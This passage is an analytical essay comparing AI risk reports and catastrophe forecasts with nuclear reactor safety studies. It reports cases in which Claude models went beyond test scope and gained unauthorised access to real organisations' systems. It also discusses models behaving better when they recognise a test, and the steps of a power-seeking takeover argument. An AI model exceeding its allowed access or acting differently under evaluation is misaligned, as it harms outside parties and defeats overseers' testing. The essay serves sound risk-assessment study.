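A safeguard may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The company introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. However well the filters performed in tests, they gave those conversations no protection. The gap shows that a fault can remain hidden for a long time if nobody checks the whole system in use, though it does not show that any contractor wanted help with a weapon. This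 fault lasted eleven months, whereas a routine test at Kahl exposed the stuck relays after about two weeks.

### What the test results measure

Anthropic and outside testers have recorded several cases in which Claude models affected real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

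The other cases came from a different set of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched records of its models' work and found four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The table gives rough rates for each source of evidence.

| Records examined | Cases found | Rough rate |
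|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of AISI's test | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million records of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These rates show how much a failure rate depends on what the analyst counts, though they are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and one incident may involve several records. Most of the 481 million records probably came from tasks in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. Including them is like dividing a scram system's failures by hours of operation instead of by the number of times the reactor needed to shut down.

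The highest rate comes from a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the developer's usual safeguards against hacking were off. It is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's session would go wrong. Even for that test, the 95% confidence interval from 43 runs is wide, at about 10% to 36%.

The four other incidents also had a shared cause. One company built all the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the open internet, but Claude had been told it was working in a simulation. The developer would overstate the evidence by counting these as four independent signs of misalignment. Still, the error does not fully explain the incidents, since a safe system should cope with some mistakes by the people running it.

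A model may also behave better during a test than in use if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. An invented calculation shows why it matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that testing would miss the problem 20% of the time. If an aligned model always passes, then after a pass the chance of misalignment falls to

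(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If misaligned models usually recognise the test, so that it misses 90% of them, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is still 9.1%. Running the same test a million times would not help, because every run would have the same weakness. Pumps and valves cannot recognise a test, though engineers must still allow for differences between test conditions and real accidents.

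### Omissions and newer models

One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which raises the problem of completeness that the Lewis group discussed. The company's search for incidents shows how easily something can be omitted. Its first search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of records in which a model had internet access. Anthropic noticed these records in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

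The wider search is useful evidence, and a nuclear regulator could never have checked so many events. But rediscovering four known incidents is only a modest test of the search. If it had an independent 50% chance of finding each one, it would still find all four one time in 16. As a reviewer, Claude might also overlook the same kinds of behaviour that it fails to recognise in its own work.

Even a complete assessment may soon be out of date. Rasmussen's team extended its results from two reactors to 98 others, most of which would run for decades without fundamental changes, whereas AI developers have to extend theirs to models that may work differently within months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Limiting the scope is better than assuming that every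 new model will resemble the last, but the developer still needs a reliable way to tell when a model falls outside it.

The August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores from a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The scores did not rise steadily, so a developer could not safely have predicted the third from the first two. Mowshowitz also thought that a report describing the situation a month earlier was less useful than it would have been a year before, when AI was advancing more slowly.

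### Outside review

Readers of WASH-1400 could in principle see the whole calculation, though they had trouble following it, whereas AI developers often keep some of the evidence behind their risk reports secret for security or commercial reasons. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, lists one appendix only as redacted. Outside reviewers and the terms on which they work therefore matter more for these reports than they did for WASH-1400.

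METR's two reviews of the August report had different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after receiving its comments but did not change their conclusions. For the review of automated research, METR had extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

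The second arrangement gives readers more reason to trust the review. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it presents, but they may not learn what it leaves out. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment and included that review in the report. This may have caught mistakes, but it is weak independent evidence because the model was reviewing an argument about its own safety.

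In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the risk that agents would run without authorisation. Because one assessor covered all four companies, the results are easier to compare than the calculations that US plant owners made with different methods. The exercise covered a single month, so it needs to be repeated regularly as companies introduce new models.

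### The case for making estimates anyway

People who build AI risk models accept many of these criticisms. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely, because an exact answer about a minor danger is less useful than "a mediocre answer to the right question". They use broad levels of likelihood because they do not think anyone can justify exact probabilities for unprecedented events. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the width of those levels especially important.

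Jackson and colleagues argue that waiting for catastrophes to validate a model would defeat the model's purpose. They suggest checking the parts of a model for which data exist, varying the inputs to see which affect the result, and comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. The Lewis group trusted the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents more than its estimate of total risk for a similar reason.

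That defence works best for choosing between safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires an estimate of the total risk. In such cases, Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions and upper bounds, but current risk models mostly give lower bounds.

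## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the burden of proof

The best-known numbers on AI catastrophe come from surveys, not risk models. The surveys ask experts how likely AI is to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, and the experts give a single percentage for the whole question. The Lewis group defended WASH-1400's use of expert opinion partly because nobody on Rasmussen's team had to guess the published core-melt rate in this way, so that defence does not extend to the AI surveys.

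### Recent surveys

The usual point of comparison is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question specified no time period, so two people who answered 5% might have had very different periods in mind.

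People who work on these risks give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Many of them had presumably chosen this work because they already thought the risk was high. They also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that respondent thought might not be bad. Self-selection can push the figure higher still. The audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

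The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The definition of the harm affected the forecasts even more than the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, but only a 1% chance of the larger catastrophe by that year with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

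*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values a life at only $100,000, so an expert thinking of money would probably give a higher probability than one thinking of deaths. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if AI companies and governments took no new measures.

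The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval covers only how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not the possibility that the experts are all wrong in the same direction. The 18 figures are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but if they were largely the same events under different names, it could be close to 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this combined probability.

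In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been, but this agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. The models learned from overlapping text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting them as 241 independent opinions would repeat the mistake of sampling a separate failure rate for each of several identical valves.

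| Who answered | Outcome | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% | Middle 50%: 14% to 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Not in the published summary |
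| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Same as the first row | Median 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

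When a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* More named malicious use, misinformation or lost jobs. This is consistent with the median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a substantial probability and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

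### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months they forecast various dangers and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few people in either group changed their minds.

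A smaller exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, chose participants because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. There were only 22 participants, so the figures represent the two groups and not expert opinion in general.

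The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers, including four on AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

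Both groups had therefore expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, though not necessarily a strong one. The 2026 panel of experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the superforecasters had assumed slow progress and accepted the same ratio, correcting their assumption would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

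The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. The institute found no meaningful link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-term risks. So far, track records are little help in choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

### Multiplying the stages

A forecaster can also divide the question into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070 on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

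| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
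| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes are enough to do that. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 57% doubles the result.

Critics of this method point out that a long list of steps tends to produce a small number, whatever the subject. They call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. It arises when the forecaster judges each step on its own and forgets that the earlier steps would have changed the odds. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal probability, and that each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and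 multiplying four of these gives 6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 33%

because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. Reactor analysts make a similar mistake when they multiply the failure rates of pumps that share a defect. Carlsmith states every step as conditional on the ones before it, so his formula is correct. Whether a person can really imagine five things having gone wrong, and then judge the sixth as if they had, is less certain.

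The objection also concerns alternative routes to catastrophe. Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of about 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt, whereas Carlsmith estimated the probability of only one broad sequence, and he says there are other ways to worry about AI. If three independent routes to catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14%.

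The choice of what to multiply can also push the answer up. Suppose humanity has to get six things right to avoid a catastrophe, and each has a 90% chance of going well. The chance that all six go well is only 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of failure. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore both use the method to support the view they started with. The method's main advantage over a direct guess is that readers can see which step they disagree about.

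Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, treated the probability of each step as uncertain by orders of magnitude. He put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thought the true figure was more likely than not to be below 3%. He warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is this wide. They can mislead about the typical case, but they matter for decisions, as they did for core melts. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 30% has a mean estimate of nearly 10%.

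### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Very small estimates have a weakness of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The probability a decision-maker needs also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

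Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of 10^-6. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a risk of 10^-3 if it does. The total is

(10^-6 × 0.99) + (10^-3 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

or eleven times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation until it gave 10^-9 would only reduce the total to 10^-5. General Electric's estimate that a scram would fail 2.4 times in 10^15 demands had this problem. Nobody could have been that sure of the argument, and the stuck relays at Kahl showed one way in which it was wrong.

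Ord and colleagues took their main example from particle physics. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven, the laboratory that had written WASH-740, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis argued in about 30 steps that the chance was below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

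The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers were the first to point this out, after the collider had run for five years, and their new calculation put the risk below 10^-12 per year. This supports the claim that experts overlook flaws, but it also shows that correcting a flaw does not always reveal more danger.

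Ord and colleagues answered several objections. One is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. They agreed that this is true in general, but noted that when the calculated figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another is that the possibility of error never goes away, so no argument could be good enough. They replied that independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail. A safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, for example, gave three separate reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth. They also conceded that their own argument might be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it was right would raise a calculated 10^-9 to about 10^-7.

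A more serious difficulty is that the formula requires the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. The example above used 10^-3. At 10^-6 the total would equal the original estimate, and at 0.1 it would be about 10^-3, a thousand times higher. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) similarly argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so any correction for this is a guess. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is overconfident than for replacing it.

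Allowing for a flawed argument also has little effect on most forecasts of AI catastrophe, because they are not tiny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is flawed. If the risk in that case is 2%, the total is 4.4%, and if it is 20%, the total is 8%. Doubt about the argument can raise or lower an estimate of this size.

### Limits on the risk

Some researchers want AI developers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and show that it is low enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have argued that companies should have to do this before they build or release the most powerful systems. Tegmark's model is the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. A 2023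 open letter, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), put a similar burden on developers but did not ask for a numerical estimate. It called for a six-month pause in some AI work and for rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The case for a limit on AI risk is that other dangerous industries have limits, and current estimates are far above any that those industries would accept. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages about one in 20,000 per year. WASH-1400 gives the same rate for core melts, but most of those would have killed nobody outside the plant.

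Proving that a system meets a strict limit would be very hard. Suppose the limit is one in 100 million (10^-8) per year, and a developer's safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the risk would then be the superforecasters' one in 20,000, flaws alone contribute

0.01 × (5 × 10^-5) = 5 × 10^-7

which is 50 times the limit, however small the calculated risk. Three independent arguments of the same quality would bring this far below the limit. But if a tenth of the flaws affected all three arguments, as in the beta-factor model, the result would be about 5 × 10^-8, still five times too high. With current knowledge, a limit like this would in practice forbid the system. Supporters may accept that, since they think nobody should build a system without much stronger evidence of safety. But they should defend it as a ban until such evidence exists, because developers could not meet it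 by calculating more carefully.

Leonie Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a compromise in 2024. Companies would state how much risk is acceptable and use that to decide which capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons, should trigger stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mainly on tests of those capabilities, which are easier to measure than the risk. The weak point is that someone still has to judge how much risk a given capability brings.

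### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe. They see three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also derive the number from a reliable theory, as physics allows for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates of this risk differ by orders of magnitude.

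They also doubt that track records can identify the best judges. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. A habit of exaggerating rare dangers could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities at least make people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress. But the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so a government cannot yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

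Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that those who want restrictions must justify their numbers, and say explicitly that opponents of restrictions do not bear the same burden. They favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that this is also a confident forecast, and that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions would make it worse.

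### Who has to prove what

The Lewis group's finding about reactors applies to both sides here. A range of 0.12% to 20% is too wide for the low figure to show that AI is safe or the high one to show that it is unsafe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its call for a halt partly with such figures, including a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. His estimate is evidence that an informed person is worried, but only weak evidence that the true figure is not 1%. The superforecasters' median is similarly weak evidence that the true figure is 1%.

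Someone who thought the concerned group and the sceptics equally likely to be right would still have to act on the average of their forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, which is about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly object that equal weights are arbitrary, but the weighted average stays above 1% unless the concerned group has less than about a 4% chance of being right.

A simple comparison shows when the disagreement matters. A restriction is worth its cost if

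*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of the risk that the restriction would remove, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost. Take a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk. If *p* is 20%, it is worthwhile when the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as the measure's cost. If *p* is 0.12%, the catastrophe would have to be about 8,300 times as bad. Required testing and incident reports could pass both tests easily if the harm is the death of billions. A worldwide halt would cost far more, so the choice of *p* could decide the matter. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *r* is negative, and a higher *p* only makes them worse.

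*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people must take a warning seriously even at a modest probability if the possible harm is enormous. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of danger without data from large statistical trials. The obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply depends on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it will not persuade them. The reply is stronger where engineers can point to a specific mechanism, as they could with the shuttle.

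Delaying a useful technology can also lead to deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of doom a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how much the planner values future generations and how large the benefits are, and no survey of AI experts can settle either. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can later lift a mistaken restriction, although it cannot recover the lost time. This favours caution where a restriction is temporary and its losses are tolerable, and less clearly where the losses would be large or the restriction would be hard to reverse.

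The remaining disagreement is over whether to start from the government's duty to justify using its power, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, or from the developer's duty to people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it, as supporters of a limit do. In the Delphi study, experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for managing AI risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. That is a strong argument for making developers supply the evidence, since they also have the best access to their systems, but it does not follow that they must supply a probability. To get a license, reactor owners had to show the AEC that their plants would survive a list of accidents, and this requirement was in place years before anyone had a credible estimate of the chance of a core melt.
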